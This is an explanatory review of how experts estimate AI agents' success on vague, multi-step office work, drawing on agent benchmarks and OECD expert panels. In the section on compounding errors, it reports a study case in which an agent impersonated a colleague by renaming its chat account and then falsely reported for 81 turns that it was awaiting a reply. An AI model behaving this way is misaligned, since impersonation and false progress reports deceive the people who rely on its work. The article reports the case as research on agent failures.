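# Expert Estimates of AI Performance on Under-Specified, Multi-Step Computer Tasks

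## What the experts are asked to estimate

Expert estimates of AI performance are judgements, usually numerical, about what AI can do now or will be able to do by some date. International bodies and research institutes collect them from computer scientists, people who know a line of work well, and experienced forecasters. Much of the recent interest is in agents, which are AI systems that act on a computer over many steps, using a browser, files or a command line. Expert estimates aren't needed for short questions with known answers, because AI can be tested on those directly. Ordinary office work is harder to judge. It tends to be multi-step, with later actions depending on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil the result. It also tends to be under-specified, meaning that the instructions leave open the goal, the inputs, the permitted means or the standard of success.

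An office might ask an agent to "sort out next week's room bookings from the mails in this inbox." The goal could be to fill in the calendar, list clashes for a human to settle, or reply to everyone who wrote. The inputs are also uncertain, because some people may have asked by phone and there may be two versions of the calendar. The request leaves the permitted means open too, such as whether the agent may move a meeting that someone booked a month ago. Success might mean that no two meetings share a room, or that the director gets her usual room, which is an unwritten rule.

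In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew up a similar list from agents' failures on 33 simulated office tasks. They treat the standard of success as part of the goal and add a category for context, meaning jargon and unwritten business rules. One of their examples is "Send the report to the team," which does not specify the team or whether to use mail or chat. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies an agent's response to such a gap by whether it asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed. Pu and colleagues point out that a question interrupts someone and holds up the work, and that many questions wear down the user's trust.

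How much the gaps matter depends on what counts as failure. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and made parts of the instructions ambiguous or removed them. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing goal. Part of that drop comes from the set-up, because agents that stopped to ask a question got no reply. They estimate that the missing-goal figure would have been 36.6% if the runs in which agents asked had gone as well as runs with full instructions. When they removed the restrictions instead, agents finished the work about as often as before, but no run counted as a success because the runs were scored against rules the agents had not seen. An expert estimating success on the room bookings must also decide whether an agent fails if it moves the director's meeting when nobody told it not to.

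### Errors over many steps

The bookings might take twenty steps. The agent opens the inbox, finds the emails about rooms, notes the date, time and number of people in each, checks which rooms are free, resolves conflicts, enters the bookings, writes to the people involved and checks the calendar. If every step must succeed, and each succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*²⁰. That is about 36% when *p* is 95% and about 82% when *p* is 99%.

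*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the formula to find the task length *H* that a model completes at a success rate *s*, which on these assumptions is *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*. For a 50% chance of success, 95% accuracy per step allows 13 steps, 99% allows just under 69 and 99.9% allows nearly 700. A gain in accuracy that is barely noticeable on single emails can therefore multiply the length of task an agent can complete. For the same reason, an expert who has watched an agent handle one email after another may infer too readily that it can manage the whole inbox.

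In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to working time. If the chance of failure is constant for each minute a human would need, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The arithmetic is sound but its assumptions are doubtful, especially the assumption that a mistake is final. An agent that books two meetings in one room on Tuesday may notice the clash when it next opens the calendar and move one of them. If it catches and fixes half its mistakes, a 95% success rate per step effectively becomes 97.5%, and the chance of completing twenty steps rises from 36% to 60%. There may also be more than one way to reach the result. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating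 Agent Capabilities*, tested a method that divides a task into milestones and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each one from the one before. The product was close to the true success rate when a run had to pass every milestone in order, but too low when only the final answer counted. In the second case, the true rate fell outside the method's margin of error for seven of ten tasks. Their tasks were strongly sequential, so the method probably underestimates success by more on office work, where the order of steps is less fixed.

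Steps are also not independent of one another. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people label the steps of some 2,500 agent runs as correct or incorrect. In the computer-use tasks, all of them done in a terminal, the step after a correct one was wrong 5.3% of the time, and the step after a wrong one 58.1%. For software engineering the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%. Because mistakes cluster, more runs are free of them than the average error rate would suggest, and the runs that do go wrong contain more of them. On the computer-use figures, about 11% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If steps were independent at that rate, 9% of twenty-step runs would be free of mistakes, but with the dependence included the figure is about 34%.

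Nor can one assume that agents will do the repairing. After a first mistake, Rahman and colleagues found, agents still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Much depends on whether the surroundings give the mistake away: software agents, which have failing tests to warn them, recovered far more often than the computer-use agents. A booking system that rejects double bookings would help in the same way, but a polite mail to the wrong person produces no error message. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an office case. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that they examined, the record already contained evidence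 against the error before the failure, and mostly no agent acted on it. (A language model did the annotating here, so the percentage is softer than the example.)

The formula is now only a baseline, which *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls a "useful null model" rather than a confirmed law. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested tasks of varying length and found that a constant proportional decline in success fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until a critical length and then collapsed, or followed a similar threshold pattern.

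Whether the risk of failure changes during a task is unsettled. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after a new analysis suggested that the risk falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that a curve of success against task length cannot show this, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all inboxes are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 90%, average success is 47% over twenty steps and 34% over forty. A single constant rate for all inboxes would give only 22% over forty steps, the square of 47%. Average success is higher than that because most attempts at the hard inboxes have already failed by step twenty, even though the risk within each inbox stays constant. Separating the two explanations requires repeated runs of the same task. Zhao finds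 no clear support for a falling risk in the existing runs, but this result depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify.

### Four different quantities

"How well can AI do this?" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

| Quantity | The question, for the room bookings | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present ability | Can AI sort out these bookings today? | Yes, no, or a point on a scale |
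| Success of one attempt | If this agent gets this inbox once, how likely is a correct result? | A probability |
| Benchmark score by a date | What share of a fixed set of office tasks will the best agent pass by the end of next year? | A percentage |
| Date of a level | When will an agent first pass 80% of such tasks? | A year, or a range of years |

A judgement of present ability is a rating, and it is hard to interpret because "can" is ambiguous. Suppose an agent has a 36% chance of success on each attempt, and attempts are independent. It then has a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 5% chance of succeeding in all three. An expert who thinks of the best of several demonstrations will say the agent can do the task, while one who thinks of letting it manage a calendar unsupervised every Friday will say it can't, even if they agree on all the facts.

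The probability of success on one attempt is more clearly defined: it is the long-run share of successes when the agent repeats the same task. But it does not determine how reliable the agent is across tasks. Huang and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds in one of three runs on every task has the same average as one that succeeds in all three runs on a third of the tasks and in none on the rest. In their results, the model with the highest average success on under-specified tasks was not the one that most often succeeded in all three runs.

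A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its score is an average of this kind. Experts who forecast the score are forecasting performance on those tasks under that rule. Whoever wrote the benchmark has already decided what counts as a correct calendar, which the manager's one-line request left open. So an accurate forecast of the score may be of little use for predicting performance in the office.

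Dates are the most fragile estimates, since they depend on the success rate chosen and on how the event is defined. The research organisation METR measures the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the lengths for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%. METR then measured a doubling in task length about every seven months. At that pace, two experts with identical beliefs would give dates more than a year apart if one assumed 50% success and the other 80%. Differences in wording can shift dates much further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at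 every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The study also distinguishes between the existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, and its use in ordinary products. For example, an agent might be able to manage room bookings in a laboratory years before any office uses it to do so.

### Who the experts are, and how organisers collect their answers

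AI researchers know how the systems work, what was hard last year and what is about to change, but they may know very little about how an office allocates its rooms. Sarma and colleagues observe that these researchers also have no track record in predicting general AI, so nobody can say how far to trust their dates, and that people who choose the field may be unusually hopeful about it. Specialists in the work, in this case an experienced office manager, know the unwritten rules and can tell a usable calendar from one that merely looks complete. They usually don't know current agents well, and a tool they tried two years ago is a poor guide to them. Practised forecasters are generalists experienced in turning scattered evidence into probabilities, and the most accurate of them in earlier tournaments are called superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which the combined forecasts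 of skilled generalists matched or beat those of experts, but the questions were well specified. Somebody must therefore define "sorted out" before the forecasters can be of much use.

Expert elicitation is the structured collection of expert judgements, usually as numbers. The organisers choose the experts, give them all the same question and background, and decide in advance how to combine the answers. The main difference from asking experts informally is that someone else could repeat the process.

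In the Delphi method, the experts first answer alone. The organisers then show them how the group answered, often with reasons, and let them revise their answers over one or more rounds. If the experts also meet to discuss, the method is usually called a modified Delphi. Answering alone first keeps a senior or talkative member from influencing the others' initial answers. The later rounds spread information, but they also put some pressure on anyone far from the middle to move towards it, so a narrower range of answers does not by itself mean the group is closer to the truth.

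Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same answers to the same items. Raters who guess will sometimes agree, so researchers often use a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, annotators reached 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake. Two language models sorting the mistakes into dozens of fine categories reached only 0.30, so the researchers drew no conclusions from those categories. Low agreement may come from the raters or from a vague question, and raters who agree can still all be wrong.

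Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events and about seventy occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Measuring calibration takes many questions with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A rating that AI "can" do the bookings can't be checked unless somebody specifies an agent, an inbox and a test.

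### Why ask, when there are benchmarks

A good test is better than expert opinion, but few good tests exist for long, vague tasks. Ord notes that the tasks in METR's study could all be scored automatically. The room bookings can't be scored that way until someone writes down every rule the manager left unsaid. *AM-Bench* does test vague instructions, but it creates them by making clear ones vague and keeps the originals as the answer key. A real manager has no such key and may discover what she wanted only when she sees the calendar.

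Scoring by hand is slow. Rahman and colleagues needed two annotators to find the first mistake in each run, and a third when the two disagreed. Wang and colleagues dropped seven records of more than 200,000 characters, reasoning that neither people nor machines read that much in one pass. Pass-or-fail scores are also uninformative when agents rarely finish. The leading models had completed only seven of the 33 office tasks that Pu and colleagues began with, so the study had to select tasks by partial credit. Tests cannot measure agents that do not exist yet, and according to Sarma and colleagues they often stop being useful within two years of release.

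The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly rich countries, set out to build measures of AI from the judgements of computer scientists. It considers that this method needs the right experts, an established process, a well-framed task, suitable test questions and a way to reach consensus. Its 2016 pilot study took its questions from the Survey of Adult Skills, a test for people that sorts questions into levels of difficulty. The computer scientists were asked to judge whether AI could answer the questions at the time, and whether it would be able to five years later.

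## Computer scientists rate a test of problem solving with computers

Stuart Elliott, who ran the pilot for the OECD, wanted to know which everyday work skills computers were close to matching. He used the Survey of Adult Skills because a great many people had already taken it, so computers could be rated on the same scale as workers. For *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017), he had computer scientists rate computers on all three skills that the survey then covered: literacy, numeracy and "problem solving in technology-rich environments". The last means using a browser, e-mail, a spreadsheet and similar tools to find and judge information, communicate and get practical things done. The OECD has given it much less attention in later work than the other two, although it is the closest of the three to an agent's job.

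### The levels of the computer test

The OECD's *Reporting the results of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* gives the official descriptions of the levels. Below Level 1, problems are well defined, and the test taker uses one function of a familiar program to meet one explicit condition in a few steps. Level 1 starts at 241 points on a 500-point scale. At this level, the goal is easy to infer from the instructions, the conditions are still explicit, and an ordinary mail program or browser is enough. Level 2 starts at 291 points and includes less familiar pages and applications. Test takers may have to define the goal themselves, but they are told what a solution must satisfy.

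At Level 3, which starts at 341 points, test takers may have to define the goal themselves, and the criteria "may or may not be explicit". Tasks can take many steps across several applications. Unexpected results and dead ends are likely, so test takers have to keep track of their progress. They must also decide which information is relevant and reliable. This is hard for people too. On average across the participating OECD countries, 43% of adults scored at Level 1 or below, according to the OECD's *Adult problem solving skills*.

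In one item that the OECD has released, the test taker acts as a job seeker. A simulated search page lists several job sites, and the test taker must bookmark those that require neither registration nor a fee. A site's first page may not mention its fee, so the test taker has to click further. The instructions give all the criteria, and the difficulty lies in checking them.

Meeting Rooms, a Level 3 item that the OECD has described, closely resembles the room bookings in the previous section. The test taker has an inbox with requests for rooms and an unfamiliar web page for making reservations, and must fit the requests around existing bookings. The test taker has to notice that the requests don't all fit, work out that somebody must be turned down, and send that person a message. The instructions don't include declining a request as a step. Still, the under-specification is mild by office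 standards, since the item has an answer key and no unwritten rules.

### How the experts rated it

Elliott brought eleven computer scientists together for two days in 2016. Their fields included language processing, reasoning, common-sense knowledge, computer vision and machine learning. They were asked whether computers could answer each question, and they responded Yes, No or Maybe.

The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* explains two limits that the organisers set on what "could" meant. The experts were to consider only current techniques that the research literature had already covered sufficiently, and they could assume that a research team had one year and USD 1 million to adapt those techniques to the test. An expert could therefore answer Yes even if no existing system could do the task, as long as a team could build one within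 that time and budget. The ratings describe what the field of AI research was able to build in 2016, rather than what any agent available to an office could do then.

The experts also had difficulty with the test itself, because tests designed for people don't set out to measure abilities that nearly everyone has. One numeracy question shows a picture of packaged bottles and asks how many there are. Most adults can answer it easily, and the arithmetic is trivial for a machine. The experts still gave it the lowest rating of all, because the packaging hides many of the bottles and a machine would have to recognise them first. The computer part of the test has the same problem. Its designers didn't intend to measure whether people can click on the right thing, but computer scientists in the OECD's follow-up study named clicking an answer as something that might give computers considerable difficulty.

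In the two-day meeting, experts who knew of a technique that would work had time to name a research article and little more. Baret, Révai and colleagues, looking back on the method for the OECD, add that the meeting was expensive, limited the number of participants, and left the experts little time to reflect on their own.

### Level 2, depending on how one counts

According to the OECD's *Setting the stage*, the pilot's main finding was that computers performed roughly like adults at Level 2 in all three skills. On average across OECD countries, more than half of adults are at or below that level. Elliott combined the ratings with data on how often people use the skills at work. He concluded that 62% of workers used them daily at a proficiency that computers were close to reproducing, and 13% used them daily at a higher proficiency. The remaining 25% did not use them every day.

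The survey places each person at the level where they would answer about two-thirds of the questions correctly. In literacy, an adult in the middle of Level 2 can answer 92% of Level 1 questions but only 26% of Level 3 questions. If the scale for problem solving with computers works similarly, the panel's 2016 rating implies that computers would complete tasks with explicit criteria more often than not, but would fail most tasks like Meeting Rooms.

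The OECD later recalculated the pilot's ratings for literacy and numeracy, though not for the computer part, and the results depend a good deal on how the answers are counted. Elliott had averaged the experts' answers to each question and then averaged across questions. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* counts a question as solvable if most of the experts who said Yes or No said Yes. If six of eleven experts said Yes to every question and the other five said No, the average would be 55% and the majority count would be 100%.

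When each question is decided by majority opinion, the pilot's panel thought that computers could answer 55% of the literacy questions: all of those at Level 1 and below, 71% at Level 2, 48% at Level 3 and 20% at Level 4 and above. (Literacy and numeracy have more levels than the computer part.) In numeracy the majority count is about 80%, which is more than the 74% that would be expected of an adult at Level 3, yet the same expert answers had contributed to a rating of Level 2. Averaging the answers preserves minority opinions but turns an even split into a score of about 50%, as though computers were middling at the question. The majority count is easier to read but discards minority opinions.

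The treatment of "Maybe" answers also affects the scores, because there were so many. In 2016, about 40% of literacy questions and half of numeracy questions drew three or more answers of "Maybe" or "Don't know". One can leave the Maybes out, or count each as half a Yes, since some experts seem to have meant a hesitant Yes. Counting them as half a Yes raises the scores in both skills. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* reports that in the follow-up study this raised the literacy score from 81% to 83% and the numeracy score from 67% to 73%, in a version that also weighted answers by confidence.

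The differences between individual experts were far larger. The OECD has published the 2016 numeracy averages of the six panellists who later took part again. Excluding Maybes, Ernest Davis answered Yes to 19% of the questions, Art Graesser to 21%, Ken Forbus to 51%, Vasile Rus to 70%, Jim Spohrer to 91% and Jerry Hobbs to 98%. They all had the same questions, instructions and two days of discussion. On a typical question in either numeracy or literacy, about three-quarters of the experts who gave a definite answer agreed, so the panel was not simply guessing. But consulting only Davis and Graesser would have given a different picture of AI from consulting only Spohrer and Hobbs.

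### The follow-up of 2021

In 2021 the OECD repeated the exercise for literacy and numeracy. Six of the original eleven experts returned and five new ones joined them. They rated 113 questions in an online survey over two weeks, on a scale of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, where 25% meant "probably not" and 75% "probably". Ten days later they met online for four hours to discuss the questions they had disagreed on most. They could change their answers afterwards, but nobody did. In September 2022 the OECD added four specialists in mathematical reasoning, who rated only the numeracy questions.

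The table gives the ratings for the harder questions and the forecasts for 2026 from both rounds. Each figure is the share of questions that most experts thought solvable. The 2016 numeracy ratings were calculated from the 2021 figures and the declines the OECD reports.

| | Rating in 2016 | Rating in 2021–22 | Forecast for 2026, made in 2016 | Forecast for 2026, made in 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
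| Literacy, Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 91% | 100% |
| Literacy, Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 3 | 82% | 63% | 86% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 4 and above | 75% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Number of experts | 11 | 11 for literacy, 15 for numeracy | 3 | 11 for literacy, 15 for numeracy |

After large pre-trained language models arrived in 2018, the literacy rating for the whole test rose from 55% to 80%. Among the six returning experts, it rose from 48% to 85%. With so few experts, the statistical evidence is weak (the difference between the two full panels has a *p*-value of 0.08, which the OECD calls significant), but the increase is consistent with developments in the field.

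The numeracy rating instead fell, from about 80% to 66%, though the OECD itself calls a decline in computers' ability implausible. Part of the explanation is that the group of experts changed. Among the six who returned, the majority ratings rose from 54% to 93% at Level 3 and from 20% to 60% at Level 4 and above. The results at Level 4 and above are also less reliable because the test has only six numeracy questions there. The experts reached a majority on five of them, so the 40% in the table represents two questions.

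Rus's numeracy average fell from 70% to 2%. He explained that in 2021 he had pictured and judged a more general system, one that would handle such tasks as flexibly as a person, and that he had not changed his mind about the technology.

### One system for the test, or one for numeracy

Rus was not alone in this. The OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* shows that the fifteen numeracy raters' averages cover the whole scale, with five between 0 and 20% and four between 80 and 100%. The organisers had asked the first eleven raters to imagine one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions. Some took this to mean a system that could reason about quantities in general, including in similar questions that were not on the test. Others treated each question as a separate problem and asked whether someone could train a system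 to solve it.

A question about a travel logbook divided the computer scientists into two groups. The logbook shows the miles that a saleswoman drove on her trips, and the test taker must work out what her firm owes her for the last one, which is the miles times the rate per mile, plus a fixed amount per day. One group argued that a question-answering system would manage this with enough similar tables to train on. The other group did not really dispute this, but they rated the question low because they doubted that the same system could also read the maps, graphs and pictures in the rest of the test.

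The two interpretations caused fewer problems in literacy, because most of the questions are passages of text and the experts could compare them with familiar research benchmarks. The experts reached a two-thirds majority on 48 of the 57 literacy questions but on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions. On the average numeracy question, 62% of the definite answers were on the winning side, and a single vote often decided the result. The numeracy score of 66% is therefore closer to a vote on what the question meant than a measure of AI's numeracy. The two camps largely agreed that a collection of narrow systems could pass the test and that a system with general mathematical ability was still out of reach.

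The OECD tried to remove the ambiguity by first giving the four experts a fuller account of the skills that the test measures, with nine example questions. It then asked them to describe a system that could take the whole test, and then to rate that system's chances on each item. All four found the task clear and none thought the variety of questions was a problem, but their ratings still differed. One expert was very negative, one was mostly positive and two were in between.

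The specialists now disagreed about how to treat the year of preparation. Research on mathematical reasoning was moving so fast in 2022 that a team with a year to spend could expect better techniques to appear before it had finished. Three of the specialists allowed for this and thought the team would probably succeed. The lowest rater considered only the techniques of the day, which could not pass the test, though he agreed that AI would probably be able to pass within a year. The preparation year was meant to make ratings of current AI more realistic, but in such a fast-moving field it led some experts to give one-year forecasts while others still rated current techniques. The OECD concluded that the time frame had to be shorter.

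Both ambiguities apply at least as much to the computer part. A narrow system for Meeting Rooms would be a program written for that particular inbox and reservation page, and a competent team with USD 1 million could surely have attempted one in 2016. A general system would be an agent that could open an unfamiliar booking tool and work out on its own that it had to refuse one request. The pilot's Level 2 rating does not show which kind of system the eleven experts had in mind, and only a general one would be useful for vague office work.

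### The forecasts for 2026

Only three of the eleven experts, Davis, Forbus and Graesser, made forecasts in the pilot, and these looked ten years ahead, to 2026. (Baret and colleagues give the interval as five years, but the abstract of Elliott's ratings chapter, the OECD's *Assessment of computer capabilities to answer questions*, gives the year as 2026.) The full panel thought that computers could already answer about 75% of the hardest numeracy questions in 2016, while the three forecasters expected 40% in 2026. The forecast in the table is lower than the 2016 rating because these three were the most sceptical raters of numeracy.

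The 2021 ratings suggest that the earlier forecasts for 2026 were partly too cautious. Halfway to 2026, the literacy rating at Level 4 and above had risen from 20% to 70%, most of the way to the 80% that the three experts had forecast. In numeracy, the six returning experts already rated AI at 60% on the hardest questions, well above the forecast of 40%, although the full panel's rating was exactly 40%. These comparisons are between earlier and later opinions, partly from the same people, so they cannot show that either set was right about machines.

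The forecasts reached their maximum with the 2021 panel. Its eleven experts forecast each question separately, and for every literacy and numeracy question, a majority expected AI to solve it by 2026. The four specialists each gave one overall forecast for numeracy, with the same result. The OECD had shortened the forecast interval to five years because researchers who apply for grants are used to saying what they will achieve in three to five years.

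The forecast of 100% is again a majority count, so a single wrong answer would not refute it. An expert's estimate of 75% counted as a Yes. If every expert had given AI a 75% chance on every question, the published forecast would have been 100%, even though the experts would have expected AI to get about a quarter of the questions wrong. A system that scored 90% could therefore be consistent with what they believed.

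As of 2026, no trial of an AI system on the complete literacy and numeracy tests appears to have been published, so the expectation for that year remains untested. So does the specialists' shorter forecast that AI would be able to pass the numeracy test within about a year of September 2022. Language and image models have improved so much since then that both forecasts are probably right for most of the questions. A trial could confirm the forecasts more easily than refute them. If a general-purpose model answered every question correctly, that would confirm them even for those who had imagined a general system. If it missed some, a defender could reply that the experts had been allowed to assume a year of work on a system built for the test, and that nobody had done that work.

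### What became of the computer part

There is even less evidence on problem solving with computers. Baret and colleagues list five further rounds of ratings up to 2022, but none repeated the computer part. Two used the literacy and numeracy questions, two used the OECD's test for 15-year-old students, and one used occupational tests. No one appears to have published a trial of a real AI system on the computer items either. In 2023 the survey replaced problem solving with computers with a test of "adaptive problem solving", according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

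The literacy ratings are a poor substitute for ratings of problem solving with computers. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a year after the panel's literacy survey, the OECD described it as an example of what language models could do, but noted that it often failed to ask for clarification when a request was incomplete. A system can read every message in the Meeting Rooms inbox correctly and still not see that it has to decline someone's request. The pilot's experts rated that kind of task only once, in 2016. The OECD has the test items and the scores of the adults who took them, so it could still find out how today's agents would do.

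## Computer scientists rate real work tasks

In July 2022 the OECD asked computer scientists about office work again, this time using tasks from occupational qualifying exams. With the literacy and numeracy tests, the experts had been unsure how general a system they were supposed to judge. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman, who describe the new tasks for the OECD, expected occupational exams to reduce this problem. The logbook question in the numeracy test matters mainly as a measure of the ability to handle numbers, so a rater has to decide how much of that ability a system must have. A task from an exam for office assistants is part of the job, so it is worth rating even if success on it implies nothing about other tasks.

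The panel rated 13 tasks from six occupations, and five of them are computer work. Three come from exams for office management assistants. In a German exam, the candidate finds several files saved in different folders, uses the spreadsheets in them to analyse complaints, and then writes an e-mail to a line manager explaining the results and proposing solutions. The OECD counted the analysis and the e-mail as two tasks. In an American exam, the candidate makes a flyer to given specifications. The other two tasks are for technical product designers, who use computer-aided design (CAD) software to draw and model objects. The candidate makes technical drawings of proposed changes to a kitchen tool in one and a 3D solid model in the other. The remaining eight tasks include naming groups of teeth, welding, perming hair and moving a half-paralysed patient from a bed to a wheelchair.

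As Staneva and colleagues describe the five computer tasks, the e-mail probably leaves the most up to the candidate, who has to think of the solutions and find a tone that suits the manager.

### Ratings from 10% to 92%

Twelve computer scientists, four of them specialists in robotics, had a week to fill in an online survey. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* gives the main question as "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out the task?" The experts could answer 0% (AI cannot do it), 25%, 50% (maybe), 75%, 100% (AI can do it) or "Don't know". As in 2021, 25% meant "probably not", rather than one success in four attempts. A week after the survey, the experts met online for three hours with two work psychologists and discussed the tasks they had disagreed on.

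The instructions were more generous to AI than those of 2016 and 2021. Baret and colleagues report that the experts could now assume any amount of development effort using established techniques. They were also to consider only the final product, and could assume that somebody had converted the exam materials into a form that suited a machine. This last assumption is a large concession for the complaints analysis, because collecting the files and merging them into one clean table is part of the candidate's work. An expert who assumed this was already done would be rating an easier task than one who imagined an agent searching through the folders.

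Average ratings per task ranged from 10% to 92%. The tasks for dental assistants, two of which were written factual questions, scored well above both the tasks that required manual dexterity and the kitchen-tool drawings, which needed more reasoning.

Kalamova then counts 75% and 100% as Yes and 0% and 25% as No. At least seven of the twelve experts gave the same answer on nine tasks, judging that AI could do four of them and could not do the other five. She calls this "full consensus", though seven of twelve is a bare majority. If every expert had chosen Yes or No by coin toss, at least seven would have agreed on about 77% of tasks, or ten out of thirteen. Answers of "Maybe" and "Don't know" make a majority harder to reach, and if they made up a fifth of the answers, coin tossing would produce a majority on only about four tasks. The count of nine is therefore weak evidence of agreement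 without knowing how often the experts used the middle of the scale. The extreme ratings are stronger evidence, since an average of 10% or 92% is possible only if at most one expert was on the other side.

The four tasks without a majority were the 3D model, the manicure, a simple welded joint and the first part of the German office assignment, which by its numbering must be the complaints analysis. Fewer than seven experts answered No for the manicure, although its average of 35% looks like a mild No from the panel.

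The experts' average ratings across all 13 tasks ranged from 30% for José Hernández-Orallo to 73% for Guillaume Avrin, with the other ten between 40% and 60%. This range is much narrower than in the numeracy ratings, but the tasks were also far more varied, so an expert who was optimistic about the spreadsheet work and pessimistic about the hair work could have the same average as one who thought the opposite. The four robotics specialists, including Avrin, were more optimistic on average than the other eight experts. Kalamova warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few people.

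In a second question, the experts saw the steps a person would take in each task and said which ones AI could carry out independently. Most thought AI could get the grammar and spelling of office documents right. They considered it moderately difficult for AI to write concisely and suit the reader and purpose. Fewer than five of the twelve thought it could present novel ideas or combine knowledge into a product design. These steps correspond roughly to the sentences, tone and proposals of the e-mail to the manager. The more a step depended on what the exam left to the candidate, the fewer experts thought AI could do it.

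The experts gave these answers four months before ChatGPT appeared. In later meetings, they said ChatGPT had closed part of the gap in the middle of this range, but they still found language models unreliable on complex instructions. They disagreed about whether such models had any awareness of a task's broader goal.

### The object that nobody named

Experts rated most of the tasks with short descriptions higher than the tasks with long ones. The OECD had varied the length to learn how much detail experts need to judge reliably. The 3D modelling task is the clearest example. The experts knew that the candidate must create a solid model with CAD software, but not how, or whether the object was a cup or a car. Staneva and colleagues list making design decisions from a functional description and known parameters among the skills this task requires, but the experts had neither a functional description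 nor parameters.

Kalamova offers two explanations. One is that a short description makes a task look simpler than it is by leaving out the difficult parts. The two design tasks fit this well. Both involve CAD and call for similar skills, but the description of the kitchen-tool task spelled out its demands. The other task's instruction to create a solid model, taken literally, could be met with a plain cube, which almost any CAD program can produce with a single command. The panel may have split on this task because experts who thought of something like a cube would have confidently answered Yes, while those who thought of an engine block would have hesitated.

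The other explanation is that the short tasks were easier. Kalamova compares two tasks for cosmetologists. The perm, which had a full description, got an average rating of 19%, and the manicure, which had a short one, got 35%. A perm involves handling somebody's head and placing rods precisely in soft hair. A manicure requires less dexterity and raises fewer safety concerns, so a higher rating is reasonable whatever the length of the description.

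The study can't separate the two explanations because every task came in only one version. A shorter description always meant a different task, and often a different kind of source document. The manicure and the 3D model come from American test blueprints, which outline what an exam should cover, whereas the kitchen tool comes from a complete German specimen exam. The OECD also had no measure of how hard the tasks were for AI apart from the ratings, because no AI system attempted the tasks.

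A better test would give some experts a short description of a task and others a long description of the same task. The most optimistic and most pessimistic experts were so far apart that two groups of six would not be enough if they rated only one task. Each expert would have to rate many tasks, half of them in short form, with the halves swapped between the groups. Even then, the test would show only whether detail lowers ratings, not which ratings are more accurate, because a long description could make experts too pessimistic by drawing their attention to every step that might go wrong.

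The raters in this study lacked details that someone doing the task might have. A candidate in the real exam would presumably receive a drawing or a part to copy. In ordinary office work, the worker often lacks the details too. Huang and colleagues found that agents failed far more often when their instructions left out the goal. If short descriptions also make experts more confident, experts will be most overconfident about the vaguest requests. The OECD's data are compatible with this but far too limited to establish it.

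### What the experts filled in for themselves

When the descriptions left out details, the experts made their own assumptions. Some searched the internet to find out what the work involved, especially in engineering, cosmetics and nursing. Even experts who knew the work had questions. The description of the perm, for example, did not mention the hair type, which determines how long the product must stay on.

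Using occupational tasks removed the need to ask what a test item stands for, but the experts still had to decide whether they were rating one general system or many specialised ones. The same question had already divided the numeracy raters. A general system might lack the data or training for a particular task, while a specialised one might do the task well but cost more than the worker it replaces. The experts were asked only whether AI could carry out the task, so cost should not have counted against a specialised system.

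The experts also thought that a robot that works smoothly in a factory might fail in a home, and that the answer often depended on how far people would adapt the place to the machine. Similarly, in the complaints analysis, a program that always finds the same columns in the same folder needs much less judgement than an agent that gets a new set of files every month, though the task description can be identical.

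To make the tasks clearer, the experts suggested that the organisers state each task's environment, constraints and objectives, show a short video of someone doing it, and perhaps have a job analyst on hand to answer questions. They liked the lists of steps, though some doubted that an analysis written for human workers would show what is difficult for a machine.

The experts also worried about errors passing from one of these steps to the next. In the office assignment, choosing an outdated file would spoil the analysis, and then even a well-written e-mail would mislead the manager. The experts rated the analysis and the e-mail separately, so an expert could rate the e-mail highly by assuming the analysis was correct. Multiplying the two ratings would not give a figure for the whole assignment, because they express confidence that AI has an ability, not how often it would succeed.

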